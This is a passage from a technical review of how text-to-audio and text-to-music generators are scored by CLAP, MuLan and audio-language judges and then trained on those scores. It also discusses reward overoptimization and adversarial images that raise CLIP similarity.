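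| Judge | Relevance, correlation within a model | Relevance, played clip | Quality, played clip | Quality, replaced clip | Same position picked in both orders | Relevance correlation under three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69% | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 78% | 0.14 to 0.16 |
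| Music Flamingo | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 99% | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25% | 0.38 |

The coefficients are small even for the best judge. If experts rate one clip's relevance one standard deviation higher than another's, Qwen3-Omni's score rises by 0.31 standard deviations. The swapped clips also come from different generators, and several attempts by one generator would probably differ less.

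In a related test of how much each score depends on the prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had the judges rate 999 clips with prompts that belonged to other clips. Qwen3-Omni's relevance rating fell, as it should, by an average of 1.57 points on the five-point scale. Qwen2-Audio's fell by only 0.06, so its rating barely depends on whether the prompt matches the music. Qwen3-Omni's large drop also suggests that most MusicEval prompts are attached to the right clips, despite the mismatches that Ma and colleagues found.

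Qwen3-Omni's quality score also fell, by 1.05 points, although the music was the same. When expert ratings of relevance and quality were used together to predict that score, relevance had a coefficient of 0.37 and quality only 0.07. The score therefore mostly measures how well the music fits the prompt, and adding it to a relevance score would largely count relevance twice.

In the third probe, the judge is given two 12-second clips for the same prompt, one after the other, and picks the better one. Each pair is presented in both orders. The gap between the experts' quality ratings serves as a control, because a judge that responds to the music should be influenced less by position when the gap is wide. Qwen3-Omni picked the same position in both orders for 30 per cent of pairs with a small gap and 19 per cent of pairs with the widest gap. For the other judges, the rate hardly changed with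 the gap, and Music Flamingo picked the second clip 99 per cent of the time. The probe covers only musical quality, so position might matter less when judges compare relevance.

The fourth probe rewords the instruction. It has no control from expert ratings, but the spread across three wordings can be compared with the spread across the five judges. For quality, the wording mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Music Flamingo's correlation on all clips fell from 0.25 to 0.00 under an instruction to act as an expert music critic. Relevance was steadier, and Qwen3-Omni's correlation on 300 clips was 0.38 under every wording. Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 0.19 to 0.00 under the critic wording, so the smaller judges still need checking.

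Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test commercial judges, and they treated relevance as one quantity. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues report separate results for genre, mood and instruments, so the published figures for "style" measure overall match.

### Which tool for which request

Putting the evidence together gives the following division.

| Request | Best available check | Evidence and limits |
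|---|---|---|
| Tempo or key | Beat tracker or key detector | Measures the property directly, but can report half or double the tempo, or a closely related key |
| Named instrument | Instrument tagger | Gives a separate result for each instrument, but only for those it was trained to recognise |
| Genre, mood or overall style | Music CLAP checkpoint or MuQ-MuLan, or a large judge such as Qwen3-Omni | 60 to 74 per cent of same-prompt pairs correct on overall match, when annotators agree on 75 per cent; no separate figures for style |
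| Property of one instrument, such as a muted trumpet | A specific question to a judge, after testing it on swapped captions | Cheng and Lerch found all four embeddings unreliable |
| Order in which instruments enter | Instrument detection with timestamps, or a judge tested on the task | Embeddings fail; the evidence for judges comes mainly from sound effects |

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) uses dedicated analysers for tempo, key and instruments. A key counts as correct only if it matches the request exactly, so a piece in F major would fail a request for D minor even though the two keys have the same notes.

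Most prompts involve more than one row of the table. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) proposes Music DSG, a metric that splits a prompt into questions about single attributes and sends each to a suitable neural network or audio-language model. For the jazz ballad, a beat tracker would check the tempo of 70 beats per minute, and an audio-language model would check whether the trumpet is muted. The results still have to be combined, and averaging them has the same weakness as it does in AnyAudio-Judge.

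Such a combined score needs separate ratings for each requirement in a prompt, which MusicEval and CMI-Pref do not have. *MIRA* (2026) shows how to collect them. Experts rated 100 clips for 25 prompts, scoring each requirement separately from 1 to 20, with about 15 requirements per clip. They were told to judge whether the requirement could be heard, not whether they liked the music. Because there are four clips per prompt, the ratings can also be used to test whether an automatic score ranks clips for the same prompt correctly. Only one expert rated each requirement, so anyone repeating the exercise should have at least some clips rated by a second expert, particularly for mood and genre.

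## Training a generator on the score

Training a generator on a similarity score usually raises that score. It is less clear whether the audio also follows the prompt better, because listeners have rarely compared a generator's clips from before and after training on the score alone. The training method also affects which of the score's mistakes the generator learns.

### Preference pairs from altered prompts

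The simplest approach is to build a set of preference pairs once and run DPO on it. *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) trained the generator Tango this way on Audio-Alpaca, a dataset of 15,025 pairs. For about 38 per cent of the pairs, Tango generated four clips per caption, and the clip with the highest CLAP score was paired with each of the other three as the preferred clip.

The remaining pairs came from altered prompts. GPT-4 rewrote a caption to make it partly wrong, for example by turning race cars into bicycles, and Tango made one clip from each version. Both clips were then paired with the original caption, and the clip from the altered caption was marked as worse. For 4,752 of these pairs, the caption had a word such as "before" or "then", and GPT-4 was told to change the order of events. This method could in principle teach a generator about order even though CLAP barely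 detects it, because the label comes from the prompt.

However, every pair also had to pass a CLAP filter, which required two LAION-CLAP checkpoints to agree.

| Requirement | 630k-audioset-best | 630k-best |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score, better clip | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Minimum score, worse clip | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gap between the two | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The minimum score gap probably removed most pairs whose clips differed only in the order of their sounds, since LAION-CLAP scores such clips similarly. The remaining order pairs have an average gap of 0.191, almost the same as the 0.193 for the whole dataset, which suggests that most of them also differ in which sounds they contain.

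GPT-4's rewrites were unreliable too. In the paper's example, it rewrote "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off" five times. Two rewrites reverse the order, two replace a sound, and one ("The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice") keeps the original order. Tango also often gets the order wrong, so even a correctly reversed caption doesn't guarantee a correctly labelled pair.

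Training took about three and a half hours on two GPUs, with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the better clips and four passes of DPO. In a listening test with 50 prompts, ratings on a five-point scale rose from 3.77 to 4.07 for relevance to the prompt and from 3.81 to 3.99 for sound quality. The error rate for event order, measured automatically on a separate benchmark, fell only from 0.882 to 0.870, so there is little sign that the generator learned to order events correctly.

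The altered prompts seem to have mattered more than the CLAP ranking. When Majumder and colleagues trained only on the CLAP-ranked pairs, the average CLAP score was 0.54, the same as Tango's. Training on the full dataset raised it to 0.57. The full dataset also had more pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

### Ranking the generator's own clips in rounds

A fixed set of pairs becomes less useful as the generator changes, because it shows mistakes that the generator may no longer make. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TangoFlux*, addressed this with CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO), which makes new pairs in every round:

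1. Draw 20,000 captions from AudioCaps and generate five clips for each.
2. Pair the clip with the highest CLAP score with the one that has the lowest.
3. Train on the pairs for eight passes, then return to step 1 with the updated generator.

TangoFlux ran five training rounds. Its generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a clip $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x$, which points from the clip to the noise. To generate a clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards to $t=0$.

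DPO carries over with velocity errors in place of denoising errors. Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the network's squared errors on the better and worse clips, and let "ref" mark the frozen copy's errors. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[(e_l-e_l^{\text{ref}})-(e_w-e_w^{\text{ref}})\bigr]\Bigr)+e_w$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap counts. The first term is ordinary DPO, which has a weakness. Suppose all the errors start at 1.00 and training raises $e_w$ to 1.05 and $e_l$ to 1.20. The bracket grows from 0 to 0.15 and the DPO term falls, although the network has become less accurate on the better clip too. The added $e_w$ discourages this. Both errors still rose from round to round in Hung and colleagues' tests, but more slowly than with DPO alone, and the CLAP score ended higher.

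Over the five rounds, the CLAP score on AudioCaps rose from 0.431 to 0.480. The KL divergence between a tagging model's labels for the generated clips and for the original recordings also improved, falling from 1.22 to 1.15. Hung and colleagues used one LAION-CLAP checkpoint for ranking and another for evaluation, but the two are closely related and probably make many of the same mistakes.

Training raised the CLAP score by 0.049, far more than best-of-N selection did. Choosing the best of 5, 10 or 15 clips from the trained generator raised the score from 0.480 to 0.494, 0.499 and 0.502, respectively. These gains fit the normal model used earlier for best-of-N selection, with a standard deviation of about 0.0125. If the scores of clips from the untrained generator vary by a similar amount, the gain from training is nearly four standard deviations, and selection would need tens of thousands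 of clips per prompt to match it.

Listeners rated TangoFlux well ahead of Tango 2, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2 for relevance on 50 difficult prompts. The test didn't include a version of TangoFlux from before its CLAP training, so the lead could come from the architecture or the earlier training. Kuan and colleagues' listening test did include a version of their model not trained on CLAP-ranked pairs, and training on those pairs improved relevance only slightly.

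### Reinforcement learning on MuLan

Preference pairs use only the ranking of two clips, whereas MusicRL uses the score itself. Write $a_t$ for each audio code, or token, that MusicLM predicts and $s_t$ for the tokens before it. When a clip gets reward $R$, Cideron and colleagues adjust the generator to increase

$$J=(1-\alpha)\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\bigl(R-V(s_t)\bigr)-\alpha\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_0\bigr)$$

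Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, and $V$ is a second network's forecast of the reward. If the forecast is 0.60 and the clip scores 0.70, training makes the clip's tokens more likely, in proportion to the 0.10 difference. If the clip scores 0.55, it makes them less likely. The KL term penalises token probabilities that move far from the original generator's, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. (The published formula leaves out the probabilities that should weight this term.)

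The reward is a single score for the whole clip, so a guitar introduction that matches the prompt gets the same credit as the wrong drums that follow it. Only comparisons across many clips can separate their effects.

Cideron and colleagues trained versions of MusicLM on different rewards and measured the MuLan and quality scores of each.

| Reward in training | MuLan score | Quality score (1 to 5) |
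|---|---|---|
| None (original MusicLM) | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| MuLan | 0.71 | 4.1 |
| Quality | 0.61 | 4.6 |
| MuLan and quality | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| User preferences | 0.55 | 4.0 |

Training on MuLan alone improved quality more than half as much as training on the quality reward did. Training on the quality reward raised the MuLan score only about a quarter as much as training on MuLan did. MuLan scores therefore seem to depend partly on how clean the audio is, perhaps because most of the music MuLan was trained on was professionally recorded. Adding the quality reward to MuLan did not lower the MuLan score.

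In the listening test, raters compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters per comparison. Against MusicLM, the version trained on both rewards won 65.0 per cent of comparisons, tied 22.1 per cent and lost 12.9 per cent. Excluding ties, it won 83 per cent. But the preference could come largely from better sound, because each rating combined adherence to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal, and Cideron and colleagues did not run this test on the version trained only on MuLan.

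The version trained on user preferences supports that reading. Cideron and colleagues collected 300,000 choices from people using MusicLM online, trained a reward model on them and used it to train the generator. Listeners preferred this version to MusicLM in 74 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Its MuLan score had fallen slightly, so a higher score was clearly not necessary to please them.

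These users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score only 51.6 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. They had no instructions to judge adherence to the text, and it seems to have had little influence on their choices, because a reward model trained without the text predicted them about as well as one trained with it. The result therefore doesn't show that MuLan is bad at measuring adherence.

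### Rewarding a set of clips

Some measures apply only to a collection of clips. The Fréchet audio distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated clips' embeddings with those of a reference collection:

$$\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2\bigl(\Sigma_g^{1/2}\Sigma_r\Sigma_g^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

Bai and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign and without the factor of 2, so the printed formula would not give zero for two identical collections.

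This distance can't be used to identify the good clips in a batch, so the DRAGON method searches for them by swapping clips between two sets. The generator makes two clips for each prompt, and one goes into each set. The set with the better reward becomes the positive set, and the other becomes the negative set. DRAGON then goes through the prompts one at a time, swaps the two clips for that prompt, and keeps the swap if it improves the positive set. Training moves the generator towards the positive set and away from the negative one, using a loss such as DPO. With an ordinary CLAP score, DRAGON doesn't need to try swaps and puts the higher-scoring clip for each prompt in the positive set.

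Because CLAP places text and audio in the same vector space, DRAGON can use a collection of music captions as its reference instead of recordings, and reward clips whose embeddings resemble those of the captions. Bai and colleagues also applied the distance to single clips by cutting each one into overlapping excerpts and treating the excerpts as a small collection. The table shows how often the trained generator's clip outscored the original generator's on the same prompt.

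| Reward in training | Higher CLAP score | Higher predicted aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score with the clip's own prompt | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| Each clip's distance from the training captions | 65.4% | 78.3% |
| Each clip's distance from the training music | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Whole batch's distance from the training captions | 59.5% | 68.8% |
| Whole batch's distance from captions by a language model | 61.1% | 64.6% |

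The second row gives a strong reason to doubt that a rising CLAP score means better adherence to the prompt. The reward in that row compares each clip with the captions as a group and never with its own prompt, yet it improved the CLAP score on more prompts than training on the CLAP score itself did. This is most likely because CLAP's audio and text embeddings lie in somewhat different regions, so moving the audio towards the captions raises its similarity to most of them. Training on the same distance measured from real music hardly changed the CLAP score, which fits this explanation. The clips may also have become clearer examples of the intended music, but the CLAP score alone can't distinguish that from a general shift towards the captions.

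Bai and colleagues asked 21 people to compare the overall quality of five-second excerpts, none of them from the generators in this table. A generator trained on the aesthetics predictor beat the original generator 60.2 per cent of the time, and one trained on the distance from real music in a different embedding space beat it 61.0 per cent of the time. The aesthetics predictor scored the first of these above the original on 85.2 per cent of prompts, so the automatic win rate greatly overstated the improvement people heard.

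### GRPO and flow matching

MusicRL needs a second network to forecast the reward. GRPO replaces the forecast with a group average. The generator makes $G$ clips for one prompt, and each clip's advantage is its distance from the average reward in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes clips with a positive advantage more likely and clips with a negative advantage less likely. This requires a probability for each clip, which an ordinary flow-matching generator doesn't provide. Its sampler follows a fixed path from the initial noise, so its steps aren't random and have no probabilities for training to adjust.

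*Resonate* adopts a solution from image generation, called Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh noise at every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\bigr)\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\,\epsilon$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. Because $\Delta t$ is negative, the second part of the bracket removes slightly more of that noise than usual, which offsets the fresh noise added at the end of the formula. The clips therefore follow the same distribution as before, but each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean. The fresh noise has strength $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where the developer chooses $a$. The paper's continuous version swaps $t$ and $1-t$, which is inconsistent with its definition of $x_t$.

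Training can now compare how likely each step is under the new and old generators. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the quantity to increase is

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\bigr)$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the original generator. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a step in a successful clip gains nothing further once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Every step in a clip has the same advantage, as every token does in MusicRL.

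### When the reward misses the order

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into strong training signals. Suppose four clips generated for the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts" all contain both events, and a CLAP reward scores them as follows.

| Clip | CLAP score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Car, then dog | 0.412 | +1.26 |
| Dog, then car | 0.411 | +0.63 |
| Dog, then car | 0.409 | −0.63 |
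| Dog, then car | 0.408 | −1.26 |

The mean is 0.410 and the standard deviation is 0.00158. The top clip's lead of 0.002 over the mean becomes an advantage of about +1.26 (or +1.10 if the code divides by $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation). GRPO therefore reinforces the only clip with the wrong order and makes two correct clips less likely. Scores of 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would produce the same advantages, although those gaps are 100 times as large.

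If the score is unrelated to order, the reversed clip scores highest only by chance. Over many groups these mistakes cancel out, so the generator learns nothing about order, but its other updates become noisier. A slight but consistent bias does more damage. If clips that begin with a car score 0.002 higher because the engine is a little clearer, the generator gets a full-sized update towards the wrong order every time this prompt comes up.

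A developer can limit this by adding a constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.01, the top advantage in the table falls to 0.17, while in the group with the wide gaps it falls only to 1.19. Among the pair methods, Tango 2's filter would discard the clips scoring 0.412 and 0.408 because their gap is below 0.05, but TangoFlux's ranking has no minimum gap and would train on them.

### A CLAP reward against a judge

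*Resonate* directly compares a CLAP reward with an audio-language model used as a judge. Its generator has 470 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 million audio-text pairs before reinforcement learning. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps on AudioCaps prompts, with 24 clips per group and a noise level $a$ of 0.7. The judge was Qwen2.5-Omni, and its reward was AQAScore, the probability that it answers "yes".

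The evaluation used 1,500 prompts from TTA-Bench. Microsoft CLAP supplied the CLAP score, and a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, supplied AQAScore. Production quality came from a separate predictor that rates only the audio.

| Training | CLAP score | AQAScore | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.923 |
| DPO | 0.462 | 0.676 | 5.924 |
| GRPO with CLAP reward | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.063 |
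| GRPO with judge reward | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.064 |

Each reward did best on its own kind of measure, as expected, so it is more useful to compare how much each improved the other measure. The judge reward achieved 86 per cent of the CLAP run's gain in CLAP score, while the CLAP reward achieved 70 per cent of the judge run's gain in AQAScore. This favours the judge only modestly, because the difference in CLAP score is 0.003, the paper reports no repeated runs, and the judge that evaluated the clips comes from the same model family as the one that rewarded them.

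The table doesn't show whether the judge improved event order. Many TTA-Bench prompts describe sequences, but the AQAScore question is whether the audio contains the events, and the paper gives no separate results for order.

GRPO clearly beat DPO on both measures. But the paper reports only one DPO setting and doesn't compare GRPO with TangoFlux's method of making new pairs in every round. Results also improved steadily as the group size grew from 4 clips to 24. At a noise level of 0.9, the AQAScore fell slightly to 0.732, and the paper warns that this much noise can easily lead to reward hacking.

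In the listening test, ten experts rated ten clips. Relevance rose from 3.37 before reinforcement learning to 3.83 after training with the judge, and overall quality rose from 3.44 to 3.86. If the published spreads are standard deviations and all 100 ratings per generator are independent, the standard error of the 0.46 gain in relevance is about 0.12. If the experts largely agree on each clip, the effective sample is closer to ten and the standard error could approach 0.38, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain. The experts did not rate the generator trained on CLAP, so the test can't show whether people prefer the one trained with the judge.

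### Adding CLAP to other rewards

In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained TangoFlux with GRPO on the sum of three rewards: the CLAP score, the KL divergence between a tagger's labels for generated and real clips, and the Fréchet audio distance. The KL reward needs a recording for each caption, so this method cannot train on captions alone.

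Before GRPO, TangoFlux was fine-tuned on an internal audio collection with more detailed captions written by language models. This raised the CLAP score from 0.326 to 0.546, about ten times the gain from GRPO with all three rewards, which then raised it to 0.567. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from familiarity with the collection rather than better captions, but the paper doesn't test the two separately.

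With CLAP as the only reward, the CLAP score reached 0.565 but both other measures got worse. The summed reward avoided this. Fréchet distance fell from 161.9 before GRPO to 158.8, and KL divergence fell from 1.028 to 1.012. These changes are small, and the published margins are about ±0.03 on the CLAP scores and more than ±5 on the Fréchet distances. Gu and colleagues also evaluated the model with the same three kinds of score they trained it on, and no human listeners rated the results.

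The paper omits several details needed to repeat the experiment. The printed formula adds the three rewards, although lower is better for two of them, so the code must reverse their signs. The paper calls the sum weighted but gives no weights. If the reward used the same scale as the reported distances, which are around 160, the distance could easily outweigh a CLAP score of about 0.5. GRPO also needs a separate reward for each clip, and the paper doesn't explain how to get one from a distance between collections of clips. DRAGON's distance for single clips would be one way.

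### Training and scoring with CLAP

*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the TuneJury team's entry in a text-to-music challenge at ICME 2026, a multimedia conference. The challenge ranked entries partly by CLAP score, and the team also used CLAP similarity twice in training.

One use was expert iteration, which trains a generator on its own best clips without worse clips for contrast. The generator produced about 630 clips, which were ranked by an equal blend of TuneJury's score and CLAP similarity. Five copies of each of the top 64 were added to the training set, and training continued, ending with a short run on the selected clips alone. The other use was a round of preference optimization on 2,000 pairs ranked by CLAP.

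The table follows the entry through its stages on 100 prompts. The Fréchet distance also uses CLAP embeddings, and lower is better.

| Stage | CLAP score | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with TuneJury scores as an extra input | 0.262 | 0.468 |
| After expert iteration | 0.290 | 0.432 |
| After a change in how the score enters the network | 0.283 | 0.427 |
| After CLAP-ranked pairs | 0.285 | 0.424 |
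| Same generator, different random seed | 0.300 | 0.437 |

The CLAP-ranked pairs raised the CLAP score by 0.002, while changing the random seed raised it by 0.015, so Kim and colleagues rightly describe the gain as noise. Expert iteration produced a larger, statistically significant gain, but the 320 added copies were less than 0.1 per cent of the training set. There was no run with randomly chosen clips, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the selection and how much from the additional training.

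Even a clear gain in this setting shows only that the optimisation worked and carried over to prompts outside the training set, not that people would hear a closer match to the prompt. Any feature that increases CLAP similarity without improving adherence would raise the score in both training and evaluation. TuneJury isn't an independent check either, since its input includes CLAP embeddings.

The challenge's third measure used an audio-language model to judge how many of the requested concepts each clip covered. It could have served as a held-out scorer, but Kim and colleagues report it only for the finished entry, which scored 0.763. Without an earlier score, we can't tell whether training on CLAP improved it.

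## Overoptimization and the evidence from image generators

Overoptimization means raising a reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or begins to fall. It is defined by two curves, the reward and an independent measure of quality, each plotted against the distance between the trained generator and the original one. Both curves usually rise early in training, and overoptimization begins where quality peaks while the reward keeps rising.

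The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the trained generator and $\pi_0(x)$ its probability under the original. If every output of the trained generator is 2.7 times as probable as it was before training, the divergence is 1.

### Curves fitted to language models

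The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Drawing such curves with human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

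$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

For best-of-$N$ selection, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

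The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as one that stopped at the peak would lose everything it had gained.

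*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to DPO and related methods by fitting the reinforcement-learning formula, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. DPO therefore still overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain.

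In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons and found that the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the two are hard to tell apart. Under either formula, collecting more comparisons raises the highest score only slowly. The result does not apply directly to CLIP or CLAP, which learn from captions rather than comparisons.

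### A worked case for best-of-N selection

For best-of-$N$ selection, the KL divergence depends only on $N$, as long as no two outputs tie. Let $u$ be an output's rank under the score, from 0 for the worst the generator makes to 1 for the best. Before selection, $u$ is uniform. The winner of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/N$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

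Suppose the gain in true adherence is $d(1-0.4d)$, with invented coefficients. The score column gives the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws, in standard deviations of the score.

| Clips generated | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in score | Gain in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
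| 50 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 3.3 | 0.00 |

Adherence peaks near $N = 12$, and by $N = 1{,}400$ the selected clip is no better than a random one. This decline can't be detected from the score, which rises almost linearly with $d$, by about 1.3 standard deviations per unit. The peak is broad, so choosing from 4 clips gives 87 per cent of the best possible gain, and choosing from 50 gives no more than that.

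The normal model used earlier for best-of-$N$ selection has no bend, so the gain it predicts never falls as $N$ grows. In that model, an initial slope of 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between score and adherence, far higher than any measured for CLAP. At a correlation of 0.28, the slope would be about 0.37, and with the same bend of 0.4 the gain would peak at $N = 2$. The bend for CLAP may not be 0.4, but selection with a weak score plausibly starts to do harm at a smaller $N$.

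### Noise, ignored features and unfamiliar inputs

Part of any score is noise, and selection favours outputs whose noise happens to be positive. If the score equals adherence plus independent noise, and both are normal, a clip that scores $s$ above average has an expected adherence of

$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{adherence})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{adherence})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

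above average. With a variance of 1 for adherence and 3 for noise, a clip that scores 2 points above average is on average only 0.5 better. The score then exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means better adherence. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise of this kind cannot make the gold curve turn down.

Features that the scorer ignores can deteriorate during training. An object detector gives the maximum score to a picture with the right objects and no background. If leaving out the background makes the objects easier to detect, training will remove it. A feature can also deteriorate by accident, because the reward doesn't penalize the change. A generator trained on CLAP could get worse at event order without losing any reward.

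The remaining cause is inputs unlike the scorer's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are also better. The model continues to reward length in answers longer than any it was trained on, where extra words no longer help. They expect such unfamiliar inputs to account for most of the downturn. CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, has a similar weakness. Its contrastive loss trains it to score ordinary pictures low against the wrong captions, but does little to keep coloured static from scoring highly.

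Researchers disagree about whether better rewards would prevent reward hacking. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced a method called DRaFT, treats it as a sign of flaws in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) claims to prove that it follows from maximizing expected reward, whatever the reward. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as hacking. A generator that only maximizes expected reward should make just the highest-scoring output for each prompt. With a perfect reward, every such output would be excellent, but the variety for each prompt would be lost. A reward that scores each output separately, as an adherence reward does, can't measure that loss.

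### Following the scorer's gradient

Best-of-$N$ selection, DPO and most reinforcement learning use only the scores of outputs the generator has already made. An output that exploits the scorer has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it. CLIP and CLAP are also differentiable, so a developer can compute how a small change to each pixel or audio sample would change the score. DRaFT passes this gradient back through the whole sampling process to the generator's weights.

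Small changes to an image can raise its score far more when they follow the gradient than when they are random. CLIP commonly receives an image as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a small change to any one number moves the score by the same amount, up or down. If all the numbers change in random directions, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is about 388 times the effect of one number (the square root of 150,528). If every number changes in the direction that raises the score, which the gradient gives, the total is 150,528 times the effect of one, though the image looks much the same in both cases.

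*FuseDream* (2021) demonstrates this on CLIP. One gradient-based attack barely changed a natural image but made its CLIP similarity to the text much higher. Searching for an image by maximizing the CLIP score directly could also raise the score while leaving the image close to its starting point. The weakness remained in 2025, when *FoCLIP* raised similarity scores by 27.3 per cent on average while also constraining visual quality. Converting the altered images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for the originals, so much of the added similarity depended on fine colour differences.

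*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from random images and optimizes them to match a text. Ordinary CLIP produces mainly noise, while versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial attacks produce recognizable features of the subject. The noise is therefore not inevitable for a model of this design, but ordinary contrastive training does not prevent it.

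*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) provides the best evidence on whether gradients matter. It searched for single images that match many captions at once. Each of its two gradient-based searches found an image that outscored every real photograph in almost all of 25 object categories. A search without gradients also found fooling images, but they were weaker. That search could only use images that another network could produce, so the lack of gradients explains only part of the difference.

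These experiments mostly alter images directly. Training a generator is more constrained, because the same weights have to work for every prompt. Even so, the DRaFT paper shows generators trained to produce pictures for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" that a classifier would label "cat".

### Training an image generator on CLIP

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator on CLIP similarity alone, using the scorer's gradient, and tracked three other scores. ICT measures how well an image matches its text. HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. The table gives changes from the original generator.

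| Training steps | CLIP (the reward) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose with almost no drop in the preference scores. Between steps 300 and 400, it gained only 0.7 points while HP lost 3.4, but a developer who recorded only the CLIP score would have had no reason to stop.

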